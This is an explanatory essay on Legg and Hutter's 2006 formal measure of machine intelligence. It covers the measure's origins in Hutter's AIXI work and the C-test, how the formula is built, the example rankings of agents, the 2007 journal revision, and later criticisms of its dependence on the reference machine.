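# Legg and Hutter's "A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence" (2006)

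## How the measure came about, 2000 to 2006

*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is a conference paper that defines the intelligence of a machine with a single equation. A machine's score is its expected reward across every environment that a computer program could describe, with simple environments counting for more than complicated ones. Legg and Hutter had worked on the idea together at IDSIA, an artificial intelligence institute near Lugano in Switzerland. They dated the text 14 April 2006 and posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 6 May. The paper appears on pages 73 to 80 of the proceedings of Benelearn, the annual machine learning conference of Belgium and the Netherlands, which met in Ghent on 11 and 12 May.

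### The trouble with existing tests

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that would work for a person, a dog, a robot and a chess program. The two best-known candidates, the IQ test and the Turing test, depend on humans.

An IQ score shows where a person stands within a human population. Psychologists scale the results so that the average is 100, and they compare children with others of the same age. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, the journal article that grew out of the paper, object that machines have no such stable population. Their performance can differ by many orders of magnitude, and the whole distribution shifts as technology advances. The questions are also designed for people. Remembering digits and doing sums once seemed to be signs of intelligence, but any computer can do both easily. A psychologist can also assume that a person taking the test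 is not just a collection of separate routines, one for number series and another for verbal analogies. A program could be built that way, and it might earn a respectable IQ while being nearly useless at everything else.

A machine passes the test Alan Turing described in 1950 if human judges, conversing with it by typed text, cannot tell it from a person. The only results are pass and fail, so the test is little help in comparing two programs that both fall far short, as every program then did. *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, a short survey by Legg and Hutter (2007), repeats a common complaint that the test measures humanness. To pass, a machine has to hide its speed at arithmetic and fake typing errors. The verdict also varies with the judges. At least one person has failed a Turing test, and a judge explained that no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

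### Reward, programs and simplicity

Legg and Hutter based their own measure on the setting of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. The agent (the system under test) sends an action to its environment, the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward, and the cycle repeats. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a guessing game played with two 50-cent coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up (0, 1 or 2) and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. If they are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess. An agent's "value" in an environment is the total reward it can expect to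 collect there.

Researchers cannot explain to a rat what it is supposed to do in an experiment, so they give it food when it does the right thing. Legg and Hutter also use rewards instead of instructions, because they cannot assume that a machine understands language. A drawback they know from animal research is that a poor result may mean either that the subject could not solve the problem or only that it never worked out what the problem was.

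Legg and Hutter also had to define "all environments" for their measure, and they used the theory of computation to do so. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program, given enough time and memory. An environment is computable if some program on such a machine can work out the probability of each next observation and reward. A computable environment can therefore involve chance. For example, a very short program can state that a fair coin has a one-half probability of landing heads or tails, even though no program can predict the tosses.

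Programs can also be used to measure how complicated something is. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, since a very short program can print them. For a random string of the same length, the shortest program is usually about as long as the string. Most strings are like this, because there are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand, at any given length, can have a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

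The exact value of K depends on which universal Turing machine runs the programs. Legg and Hutter call their choice the reference machine. Choosing a different one changes the complexity of any object by at most a fixed number of bits, because one universal machine can imitate another using a translating program whose length does not depend on the object. A more serious limitation is that K is incomputable, meaning that no procedure can find the shortest program for every object.

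Legg and Hutter used K to make Occam's razor precise, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Almost anyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will answer 10. Yet the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, and its next number is 58. An examiner would mark 58 wrong because the rule behind it is more complicated, even though that rule also fits the four numbers. Intelligence tests therefore already reward the use of Occam's razor, and Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to do the same. They gave each environment the weight 2^(-K). Every extra bit in the shortest program halves the weight, so an environment that is ten bits more complex than another counts for about a thousandth as much.

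### Hutter's ranking of agents

The measure grew out of work Hutter began alone. In April 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, he observed that intelligence comes in degrees. He pictured a smooth series from crystals through viruses, bacteria, plants and apes to human beings, and perhaps on to AI systems. He reasoned that the most one could hope to find was an order relation, a rule that ranks systems by their intelligence. If the ranking had a top, the system there would be the most intelligent one possible.

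Hutter also had a candidate for the most intelligent agent. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff had developed a method for predicting the next symbol in a sequence without knowing what process generates it. The method considers every computable process that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to simpler ones. Hutter extended it from passive prediction to an agent whose actions affect what happens next. He called this agent AIXI, which he first wrote as AIξ after the Greek letter for the weighted mixture of environments. At each step, AIXI weights every computable environment by its simplicity and how well it fits the agent's history, considers the possible futures, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

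AIXI is useful as a definition of the ideal agent, but no computer can run it because it relies on K. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) also describes a reduced version that a computer could run in principle. This version is at least as good as any other agent whose program is at most l bits long and takes at most t steps per cycle, but it needs on the order of t·2^l steps itself. Even with a limit of 100 bits, that is about 10^30 times t.

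In the same text Hutter defined the ranking, which he called the "intelligence order relation"; it is also Definition 5.14 of his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. One agent is at least as intelligent as another if, after every possible history, its expected future reward is at least as high, averaged over all computable environments with the simplicity weights. AIXI comes first because it always picks the action that maximises this expected reward. If each of two agents is ahead after some histories, the relation does not rank them, and when it does rank two agents, it does not measure how far apart they are. Legg and Hutter's measure keeps only the comparison at the start, before any history has built up, and expresses it as a number, so any two agents can be placed on the same scale.

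Legg and Hutter say that the measure derives from the order relation, and that Hutter constructed the relation to reflect AIXI's equations. AIXI's maximal score therefore follows from how they built the scale and is not independent evidence that the scale captures intelligence. That claim has to rest on the informal definition they start from.

### The C-test

Another line of work had reached the same mathematics through intelligence testing. In 1998 the Spanish computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and N. Minaya-Collado published a definition of intelligence based on a variant of Kolmogorov complexity, and a set of letter puzzles graded by it. In *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, Hernández-Orallo (2020) recalls that he wanted, among other things, a measure that comes in degrees, does not use humans as the reference, and treats intelligence as a kind of information processing.

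The resulting C-test looks much like part of an ordinary IQ test. One puzzle, with a complexity of 9, asks for the letter after a, d, g, j. The answer is m, since the series skips two letters each time. A harder puzzle, with a complexity of 12, runs a, a, z, c, y, e, x. It alternates between two series, a, z, y, x and a, c, e, so the next letter is g. The test is new in that it calculates these complexities with a formula, without regard to how many people answer correctly.

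Because nobody can compute K, Hernández-Orallo used Kt, a substitute that Leonid Levin had introduced in 1973. Kt depends on a program's running time as well as its length, so a short program that runs for an enormous time no longer counts as simple. The C-test also includes only puzzles in which one explanation is much simpler than any other, so the right answer is clear. Hernández-Orallo tried the test on people, with results that Legg and Hutter call "intuitively reasonable". As of 2007, they knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test.

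Their objection was that the person taking the C-test is a spectator. Continuing a series of letters takes insight, but the letters do not change in response to what the test-taker does, whereas success in the real world depends on choosing actions with an eye to their later effects. Legg and Hutter summed up how the theories relate in a small table, in which "universal intelligence" is their 2007 name for the measure:

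| | Subject only predicts | Subject also acts |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical ideal | Solomonoff induction | AIXI |
| Way of scoring subjects | C-test | Universal intelligence |

The table does not show whether the measure grew out of the C-test or the two only share earlier sources. Hernández-Orallo counts universal intelligence among the proposals that followed his approach. Legg and Hutter call the C-test related work and trace their own formula to AIXI. The equations support their account, since the measure follows directly from Hutter's order relation and takes no component from the C-test. However, Hernández-Orallo was the first of the three to test real subjects with a score based on program length, which the 2006 paper did not attempt.

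### The 2005 poster and the press

The measure first appeared in print in a two-page poster paper, *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005). Legg and Hutter presented the poster at IJCAI, a leading international conference on AI, held in Edinburgh from 30 July to 5 August 2005. They argue that expert definitions of human intelligence disagree in detail but share the idea of an individual dealing with surroundings it does not fully know, where its intelligence has to do with how well it succeeds. From this they drew an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they kept almost unchanged in 2007.

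Journalists wrote about the measure before a full paper existed. On 13 August, eight days after the conference closed, *New Scientist* ran Duncan Graham-Rowe's article "Spotting the bots with brains". In it, Blay Whitby, a British specialist in the philosophy of AI, predicted objections to the test but called it "a good start".

That comment reappears in a longer piece, *Measuring the intelligence of a machine*, published in November 2005 in the first issue of the French magazine *Le Monde de l'intelligence*. Fievet (2005) saw the theory's chief merit as its flexibility, since it applies to software and robots of every kind. Legg and Hutter told him that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would get a very low score because it could do nothing outside chess. They were content with that result because they saw intelligence as a strong ability to adapt.

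Legg also told Fievet how people had reacted so far. He said the response had generally been "very positive" and that many people wanted a clean definition of intelligence that did not centre on humans. The critics he described believed that no formula could define intelligence, and so concluded that this one must be wrong. Legg regarded that as an objection in principle, not a specific criticism. He was hardly neutral, and his critics had only two pages to work from.

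Fievet wrote of a "Legg-Hutter test" and noted that the world was still waiting for a practical version. In their eight-page Benelearn paper of May 2006, Legg and Hutter built up the definition step by step and left the design of a workable test, with some computable substitute for K, to later research.

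## How the 2006 paper builds the measure

Legg and Hutter start by quoting six definitions of human intelligence from psychology, five by individual authors and one that Linda Gottfredson published with 52 expert signatories. The shortest, by W. F. Dearborn, is "The capacity to learn or to profit by experience." W. V. Bingham's definition is about an organism's ability to solve new problems, and David Wechsler's is about acting purposefully, thinking rationally and dealing effectively with the environment.

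All six definitions describe something that deals with a situation outside itself, so the measure needs an agent and an environment. They also connect intelligence with success, so the agent needs a goal. Finally, they stress learning and adaptation, from which Legg and Hutter infer that the agent cannot fully know its environment in advance. An intelligent agent must therefore cope with many possible environments, though it need not be the best in any one of them, especially before it has had time to learn. This leads back to the informal definition in the 2005 poster, which the rest of the paper formalizes: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

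The six definitions illustrate this sentence more than they test it, because Legg and Hutter picked them as examples of one common view. L. M. Terman, by contrast, defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, which Legg and Hutter rejected in 2007 because it leaves "abstract thinking" undefined. In 2006 they called their own definition "fairly mainstream" but expected some researchers to disagree with it. They added that anyone who wants more useful machines will want them to have the ability it describes, whatever it is called. That is a good reason to measure the ability, but it does not settle whether the ability is intelligence.

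The next step is to give the agent a goal. If the designer builds in a goal, each agent can have only one. Rewards avoid this limit because the agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, and the environment determines what earns a reward. To test an agent at chess, for example, a tester only has to write an environment that rewards winning.

In the formal version, the agent and the environment take turns sending symbols from finite sets. The environment sends an observation paired with a reward between 0 and 1, such as (warm, 1.0) or (roasting, 0.0), and the agent replies with an action. The agent, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action based on the whole history. The environment, μ, is a rule that does the same for the next observation and reward. Any system that turns a history into actions can count as an agent, however it works inside.

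### Rewards now and rewards later

The goal of collecting "as much reward as possible" doesn't specify whether early rewards matter more than late ones. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a very small environment. In each cycle the agent plays 0 or 1 and receives a reward equal to its action, so the best strategy is to play 1 every time. One agent plays at random, while another plays 0 for the first 100 cycles, 1 until cycle 5,000, and at random after that. The random agent does better over the first 100 cycles. The other agent earns twice as much per cycle on average over the next 4,900, and after that their average rewards are the same.

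Researchers in reinforcement learning usually handle this with a discount parameter γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward in cycle i counts for γ^i of its face value, and dividing by the sum of all the discounts keeps the total between 0 and 1:

V = E(γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …) / (γ + γ² + γ³ + …)

Here E is the expected value and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards. Legg and Hutter give no figures for their two agents, but we can calculate them from the formula. The random agent's value is 1/2 for any γ. The other agent gets full reward from cycle 101 to cycle 5,000 and half the reward afterwards, so its value is about γ^100 − γ^5000/2, ignoring the one-cycle delay between action and reward.

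| γ | Random agent | Agent that switches at cycles 100 and 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.9999 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The ranking reverses at a γ of about 0.993. As γ gets closer to 1, the switching agent's value falls back towards 1/2, because its endless random play outweighs everything before it. Comparing the two agents doesn't show which γ is right, and Legg and Hutter wanted a single measure, not one for each γ. In 2007 they added that any fixed γ limits how far ahead planning is useful, to roughly 1/(1 − γ) cycles. With γ = 0.95 that is 20 cycles, and for every such limit some task requires looking further ahead.

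Legg and Hutter considered replacing γ^i with 1/i², which makes an agent look ahead in proportion to its age. They preferred to drop discounting and restrict the environments instead. The measure includes only reward-summable environments, in which the total reward can never exceed 1, whatever the agent does. An agent's value is then its expected total reward. The game above does not qualify, since an agent that always played 1 would collect reward without limit. It would qualify if a correct action paid 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on.

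This removes γ from the formula, but someone still has to decide how fast the rewards shrink. One version of the same game could give no reward for 100 cycles, and another could spread its rewards thinly over thousands. The measure includes all these versions and gives more weight to those with shorter programs, so the weights still imply a preference between early and late rewards. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, states that this trade-off has no unique solution for tasks of unlimited length and that someone must choose a discounting scheme.

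Legg and Hutter also answer the philosophical objection that it seems odd to limit total reward to one unit if the environment is the whole universe. They reply that a universe contains no rewards for particular agents, because a reward is an interpretation of the state of the world. In humans, that interpretation is built in, as with the pain of touching something hot. The most accurate model would place a separate goal system between the agent and the environment and apply the limit to that system. For simplicity, Legg and Hutter include the goal system in the environment. They do not include it in the agent because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward.

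### Choosing and weighting the environments

Legg and Hutter limit the "wide range of environments" to computable rules for producing observations and rewards. There are uncountably many possible rules, and a computer could not run a test in the many that have no finite description. Legg and Hutter noted in 2007 that most environments in this unrestricted set would also have little structure for an agent to learn. The computable set still has no upper limit on complexity, and they point out that nobody has shown any physical system to lie outside it. Genewein and colleagues describe the underlying assumption, that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process, as widely accepted but not undisputed. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, has proposed that consciousness may involve incomputable physics.

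The set is still infinite, so the environments cannot all have the same weight. Any equal weight above zero would add up to an infinite total. Legg and Hutter choose the weights by considering the agent's point of view. After some experience, many environments are consistent with what the agent has seen, and it has to guess which one it is in. A sensible agent prefers the simplest, just as people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 rather than with the 58 that a more complicated formula gives. For the measure to give agents credit for this habit, simple environments must have more weight.

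The habit helps only on average, as Legg and Hutter illustrated in 2007 with a game. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Answering yes wins the note and answering no loses it, so by the thirteenth note a sensible player will say yes. But a player who says yes in round 13 is shot, so someone not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern may survive. The measure includes games like this, but the exception in round 13 makes the program longer, so they normally count for less than the version without it.

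The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. An environment may have an intricate structure and still give the maximum reward for any action. It would need a long program and so have a low weight, even though every agent does equally well in it.

Legg and Hutter chose the weight 2^(-K), which halves with every extra bit, because each bit has two possible states. The total stays finite because no valid program on their reference machine is the beginning of another. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) gives this as the reason for requiring such a machine. A steeper weighting, such as 4^(-K), would also give a finite total, so Occam's razor supports favouring simple environments but does not fix the exact rate. Legg and Hutter take that rate from Solomonoff's theory of prediction.

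The complete formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(-K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable, reward-summable environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the value of agent π in environment μ. The score Υ (Greek capital upsilon) lies between 0 and 1. It never reaches 1 because some computable environments give no reward whatever the agent does, and it never reaches 0 because others reward every agent.

An invented example with two agents and only three environments illustrates the formula. One agent, a specialist, performs perfectly in the most complex environment but fails in the two simpler ones. The other, a generalist, is mediocre in the two simpler environments and fails in the most complex one.

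| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's value | Generalist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 20 | 0.00000095 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score Υ** | | | **0.00000095** | **0.0875** |

The generalist's score is 0.6 × 0.125 + 0.4 × 0.03125 = 0.0875, about 92,000 times the specialist's. If the generalist also mastered environment C, its score would rise by only about 0.001%. The real sum, however, can include very many environments with a K of 20, so an agent that did well in a large share of them could raise its score noticeably.

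### The ranking of example agents

Legg and Hutter use the formula to rank several agents, from one that acts at random up to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical ideal agent. They prove only that AIXI ranks highest.

The proof treats the weights as probabilities. Suppose an environment is drawn at random, with a chance equal to its weight, and the agent isn't told which one it is. The weights add up to less than 1, so there is also some chance of drawing nothing and earning nothing. The agent's expected reward before the draw is the weighted average of its values, which is Υ. Legg and Hutter call the mixture of all environments ξ and write Υ(π) = V(π, ξ). AIXI is by definition the agent that maximises expected reward in this mixture, so no agent can have a higher Υ. Jan Leike, who proves the same result in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), calls it "not surprising"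 for this reason. AIXI may still do worse than another agent in a particular environment. The result also requires AIXI to use the same weights as the measure, and therefore the same reference machine.

Legg and Hutter support the claim that high-scoring agents are powerful by citing two other results about AIXI. The first is that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every agent has this property when the environments include all the computable ones. Pareto optimality therefore does not distinguish AIXI from an agent that always does nothing. For any rival to the idle agent, some computable environment gives the idle agent high reward and the rival none from the first point at which they act differently, so the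 rival does worse there.

The second result is that AIXI is self-optimising, meaning that its performance approaches the best possible, in any set of environments where a general agent can achieve this. Leike and Hutter point out that no agent can achieve it across all computable environments, so the theorem does not apply to the full set. The formula itself better supports Legg and Hutter's claim, since an agent can get close to the maximum only by doing well in the simple environments, which have most of the weight.

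At the other end, Legg and Hutter place an agent that chooses its actions at random, which they call the least intelligent agent apart from those that are trying to do badly. The lowest possible score belongs to AIXI's opposite, which minimises expected reward. They do not prove their claim about the random agent, but it is plausible because such an agent cannot exploit even the simplest pattern. An agent that repeats one action forever cannot exploit patterns either, and which of the two scores higher may depend on the reference machine. Alexander and Hutter study a version of the measure in which environments can give punishments as well as rewards. In that version, if each environment has the same complexity as its mirror image, with rewards and punishments swapped, every agent that ignores its rewards scores 0, so the random agent and the repetitive one tie.

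Deep Blue's high value at chess adds little to its score because chess takes a long program to describe. Legg and Hutter assume that Deep Blue does poorly at everything else, but they do not explain what it would do if it received symbols that are not chess positions, so readers cannot calculate its value in other environments. The weight of chess also depends on the reference machine. Alexander and Hutter note that a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs would make Υ a measure of chess intelligence.

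The next agent is a simple learner that keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. It picks the action with the highest average 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. Legg and Hutter say it beats the random agent in "almost all" environments and therefore has a higher Υ. In 2007 they also ranked it above Deep Blue, because it can learn basic patterns in many environments.

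"Almost all" is too strong, because many environments give every agent the same reward, and in some others the learner does worse than the random agent. Suppose a game lasts 50 cycles and has two actions. Action A always gives a reward of 0.001, while action B gives nothing except on its tenth use, when it gives 0.9. The random agent will almost certainly use B ten times. Once the learner has received a reward from A, it chooses B only about one time in twenty, so it will almost never get the large reward. Such games need longer programs than simple games in which the learner beats the random agent, so Legg and Hutter's order is probably right for ordinary reference machines, though they did not add up the gains and losses.

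Legg and Hutter then give the learner a longer memory, so that its table covers the last two actions, observations and rewards. In 2007 they added an environment that shows the benefit. The agent can play "up" or "down" and earns a reward each time it changes its action. The best strategy is to alternate, but the first learner cannot discover this because its table leaves out the previous action. Legg and Hutter conclude that the longer memory gives a higher score "in general", because this agent can adapt to every pattern the first one can. However, it may take much longer to do so. With ten observations, two actions and two reward levels, the first learner has 20 table entries to fill and the second has 1,600. The rewards it misses while learning lower its score, and in a reward-summable environment the early rewards may be most of the total.

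The 2007 article adds one more agent, which plans two cycles ahead. Its test environment is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward immediately. Climbing gives none, but sliding down in the next cycle gives more than five times the reward of resting for two cycles. Learners that consider only the next reward mostly stay at the bottom, while the agent that plans ahead climbs.

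Legg and Hutter do not rank human beings. They expect people to do well in very simple environments and say that only experiments could show how people would do in complex ones. In 2007 they added that much of the brain is specialised for processing signals from the human senses, so a person's score might not be much higher than that of some learning algorithms.

### Claimed virtues and admitted weaknesses

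Legg and Hutter describe the measure as valid, meaningful, repeatable, absolute, wide in range, general, dynamic, unbiased, fundamental, formal and objective. Several of these properties follow directly from the formal definition. For example, the measure is formal because it is an equation, and absolute because it gives each agent a number that does not depend on how others perform. It is valid only if the informal definition of intelligence behind it is valid. They call it dynamic because the agent interacts with its environment and has to adapt, whereas most intelligence tests consist of one-off questions.

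The claims that the measure is "unbiased" and "objective" are harder to defend. Legg and Hutter call it unbiased because it favours simple environments over complex ones, whatever the type of problem. They call it objective because it needs no panel of judges, unlike the Turing test. But an environment's simplicity depends on the reference machine, which a person has to choose. Hibbard, in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, shows that the measure can be unbiased only with some constraint on this choice.

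Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the measure depends on the reference machine. Changing the machine shifts K by only a limited number of bits, but even ten bits change a weight about a thousandfold, which is enough to reorder agents. They suggest using only simple reference machines, for example by limiting the number of internal states and symbols. They expect the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents but say it could be significant for agents less complex than the machine, which may well include the table-learners in their ranking. In 2007 they wrote that the order of the simple agents was not particularly sensitive to "natural choices" of machine, but again gave no proof.

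The other weakness they admit is that nobody can compute the weights, because K is incomputable. They propose replacing K with a measure that also accounts for running time, and name two candidates. One is Levin's Kt, which the C-test already used. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define Kt as a program's length plus the logarithm of its running time, for whichever program makes this total smallest. A 20-bit program that runs for 2^40 steps, about a trillion, comes to 60. A 50-bit program that finishes in 32 steps comes to 55, so it counts as simpler despite being longer.

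The other candidate is the Speed Prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002 as a computable alternative to Solomonoff's weights. Each doubling of a program's running time roughly halves its contribution. Filan and colleagues proved that the Speed Prior can be computed in exponential time but not, in general, in polynomial time. It is much faster to compute on sequences that are themselves quick to generate, but Genewein and colleagues still describe versions of AIXI based on a speed prior as impractical.

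Legg and Hutter did not rewrite Υ with either substitute in 2006. Either would produce a different measure, and the proof that AIXI scores highest would no longer apply because AIXI's own weights would not match the new ones. Even with computable weights, there would be infinitely many environments to try, some of which never end, so a practical test would have to sample environments and stop each run at some point.

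## The 2007 revision and the objections to the weighting

Legg and Hutter submitted a longer version of the paper to the journal *Minds and Machines* in September 2006, and it appeared online in November 2007. The article is 54 pages long, compared with eight for the conference paper. The formula looks the same, but they changed their explanation of its purpose and fixed two flaws in its definition.

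### From a test to a definition

In 2006 Legg and Hutter repeatedly called the measure a test. They wanted "a single test of intelligence for machines", and they listed "repeatable" among its virtues, meaning that a tester could apply it to the same agent many times. In 2007 they called it a definition and not a practical test, and they dropped "repeatable" from the list.

To defend a definition that nobody can apply directly, Legg and Hutter compared it with the strict mathematical definition of randomness, under which an infinite sequence is random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so in practice people run a limited set of statistical tests. If passing those tests were the definition, someone could construct a sequence that follows a regular pattern and still counts as random. Legg and Hutter concluded that researchers should keep the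 ideal definition and look for better tests. This is a good answer to the complaint that Kolmogorov complexity (K) is incomputable. It does not answer the objection that the measure depends on the choice of reference machine, because changing the universal machine can change the ranking of agents but not which infinite sequences count as random.

The first repair concerns rewards, which in 2006 came from a finite set of numbers between 0 and 1. Such a set has a smallest non-zero reward, and an agent's total can never exceed 1, so the agent can receive only a limited number of non-zero rewards. If the smallest is 0.01, it gets at most 100 of them, and nothing it does after that affects its total. In 2007 Legg and Hutter dropped the word "finite", so rewards can keep shrinking forever. They overlooked a related passage, in which the environment's signals still come from a finite set even though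 every signal includes a reward.

The new environments in the 2007 article use shrinking rewards. One of them rewards an agent for changing its action, and a change in cycle k earns 2^(-k). The first possible reward comes in cycle 3, so an agent that always alternates collects 1/4 in total, and the random agent can expect 1/8. The simple table-learner does worse than the random agent because, after its first reward, it keeps repeating the action that seemed to earn it. Its expected total is about 0.09 if it breaks ties at random.

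Legg and Hutter expect the learner with the longer memory to master this environment, but it cannot if their description is taken literally. The learner's table records the last two rewards exactly, and a reward of 1/8 or 1/16 never occurs twice, so after each reward the learner is in a situation it has not seen before. To master the environment, it would have to record only whether it received a reward, not how large the reward was.

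The second repair changes the terms of the sum. In 2006 Legg and Hutter summed over "all programs" that compute a suitable environment, and gave each program the full weight of its environment. But anyone can pad a program with useless instructions, so infinitely many programs compute each environment. Taken literally, the formula counts each environment infinitely often at full weight, and the sum is infinite. In 2007 they put the environments in a numbered list, μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, and defined an environment's complexity as the complexity of its number. The weights then add up to no more than 1, even if the list contains repeats.

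### Early reactions

By 2007 Legg and Hutter had presented the measure in posters at several conferences and in a 30-minute talk. They report that most people were sceptical at first but generally enthusiastic by the end. The most common criticism was that the definition was obviously false, a blanket objection Legg had already faced in 2005. One of them chased a critic out of the conference centre and down the street to ask for a concrete reason, but none of these critics gave one.

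The second most common criticism was that the work was obviously correct and already known to everybody. Legg and Hutter partly agreed, because anyone who accepts reinforcement learning as the general framework for AI can reach the equation fairly directly by adding Occam's razor and some complexity theory. But they replied that nobody had combined these parts before, and that most of their work was arguing that the result deserves to be called "intelligence".

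Legg was more open about the reference machine in an online discussion in June 2007 than in the article. He wrote that the machine is to some extent a free parameter of the definition, and that although Kolmogorov complexity depends little on the machine, this "only affords so much protection". He suggested allowing only machines that reflect the structure of our universe, or measuring complexity relative to a store of knowledge such as Wikipedia. Legg and Hutter mention the second option in their survey of tests as a way to make the measure reflect world knowledge. Using such a store would shorten the programs for environments that resemble things people have written about, so the measure would lose some of the independence from human concerns that they wanted.

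The article also answers some philosophical objections. Ned Block described a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up its answers in a gigantic table. John Searle imagined a person in a room who follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters and produces sensible replies without understanding them. Legg and Hutter reply that they define intelligence by performance, so a machine that uses a table to succeed in a huge range of environments has a high score. Understanding matters for their purpose only if it affects performance, and the measure already includes that effect. This reply is consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour.

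Leike and Hutter later proved that such a table can score almost as well as AIXI on a version of the measure with discounted rewards. What happens after some point hardly affects the score, so the table only has to list AIXI's actions up to that point. With a discount parameter of 0.95, for instance, 90 cycles are enough to come within 0.01 of AIXI's score. Even if the environment can send only two different signals, that table needs about 10^27 entries, and because AIXI is incomputable, there is no general procedure for filling them in.

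Another objection was based on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It states that all optimisation methods do equally well on average over all finite problems. Bruce Edmonds argued that this makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter answered that the theorem requires all problems to have equal weight, and their measure weights problems unequally.

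### Hibbard's two results

Hibbard showed that equal weights can make a measure of this kind give every agent the same score. He considered environments with a finite number of internal states. Each environment is defined by a table that lists the next state, observation and reward for every combination of state and action. He assumed that an environment never returns to an earlier state, and gave the same weight to all environments with the same number of states. Every agent's score is then the average of the possible rewards, which is 1/2 if the rewards are 0 and 1.

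The proof relies on the fact that changing the reward in any one entry of an environment's table gives another table in the set with the same weight. The agent's experience is identical in both environments until it reaches that entry, so it cannot tell which reward is coming, and all rewards are equally likely at every step. If states could recur, the agent could repeat an action that had given a high reward, but Hibbard assumes that they cannot. The result supports Legg and Hutter's reply to Edmonds, because a useful measure has to favour environments in which the past helps predict the future, but it does not show that the weighting has to be 2^(-K).

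Hibbard's other result addresses the 2006 paper directly and concerns the reference machine. Hibbard proved that for any environment and any positive number ε, there is a universal machine on which that environment has weight 1/2 and all other environments together have weight less than ε.

Suppose the environment is chess and ε is 0.001. Hibbard's construction then works as follows:

- The one-bit program 1 runs chess, so chess has a complexity of 1 and a weight of 1/2.
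- Programs that start with between one and ten zeros, followed by a 1, never finish.
- If a program starts with eleven zeros, the machine removes them and runs the rest as an ordinary universal machine would.

Every environment except chess now needs eleven extra bits, which divides its ordinary weight by 2,048. These environments have a combined weight of less than 0.001. If Deep Blue's value at chess is 0.9, its score is at least 0.45. If the simple table-learner's value at chess is 0.01, its score is below 0.006, even if it performs perfectly everywhere else. This reverses Legg and Hutter's ranking of the two.

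The theorem that K changes by only a limited number of bits holds here too. The complexity of other environments rises by at most eleven bits, and that of chess falls by the length of its ordinary program. These limits are fixed, but they still allow any ranking that depends on chess.

Nobody would pick this machine by accident, since its designer has to build in the rules of chess and an opponent. Legg and Hutter's proposal to limit the machine's states and symbols would probably exclude it. Hibbard concluded only that the measure needs some such constraint. He proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because numbers describe much of the physical world. He also proposed a minimum and a maximum program length, so that a few very short programs could not dominate the score. Legg and Joel Veness later responded with experiments in *An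 Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). By the time of *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard was considering constraints like Legg and Hutter's, such as choosing the universal machine with the fewest states.

### What a bad reference machine does to AIXI

Hibbard had already noted that another agent could outscore AIXI if the measure uses a different reference machine from AIXI's. Leike and Hutter used what they call a "dogmatic prior" to work out how low AIXI's score can fall.

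They start from any computable rule of behaviour, such as "do nothing". They then define an environment that behaves like the usual weighted mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows the rule. If the agent breaks the rule, the reward is 0 forever, which they call "hell". Finally, they choose a reference machine that gives this environment most of the weight.

An AIXI built on that machine almost never tests the threat. While it follows the rule, the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture produce the same observations, so it gets no evidence against the threat. With ε set to 0.01, it remains about 99% confident that breaking the rule leads to hell. It therefore expects a reward of less than 0.01 from any other action, so it follows the rule whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

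Three conclusions about the measure follow:

- With the measure's own machine fixed, an AIXI that uses a badly chosen machine can score as close to the minimum as one likes.
- With AIXI fixed, there is a machine for the measure on which AIXI scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1. It gives nearly all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to permanent maximum reward.
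- For any computable agent, including one that does nothing, there is a machine on which its score is almost the highest possible.

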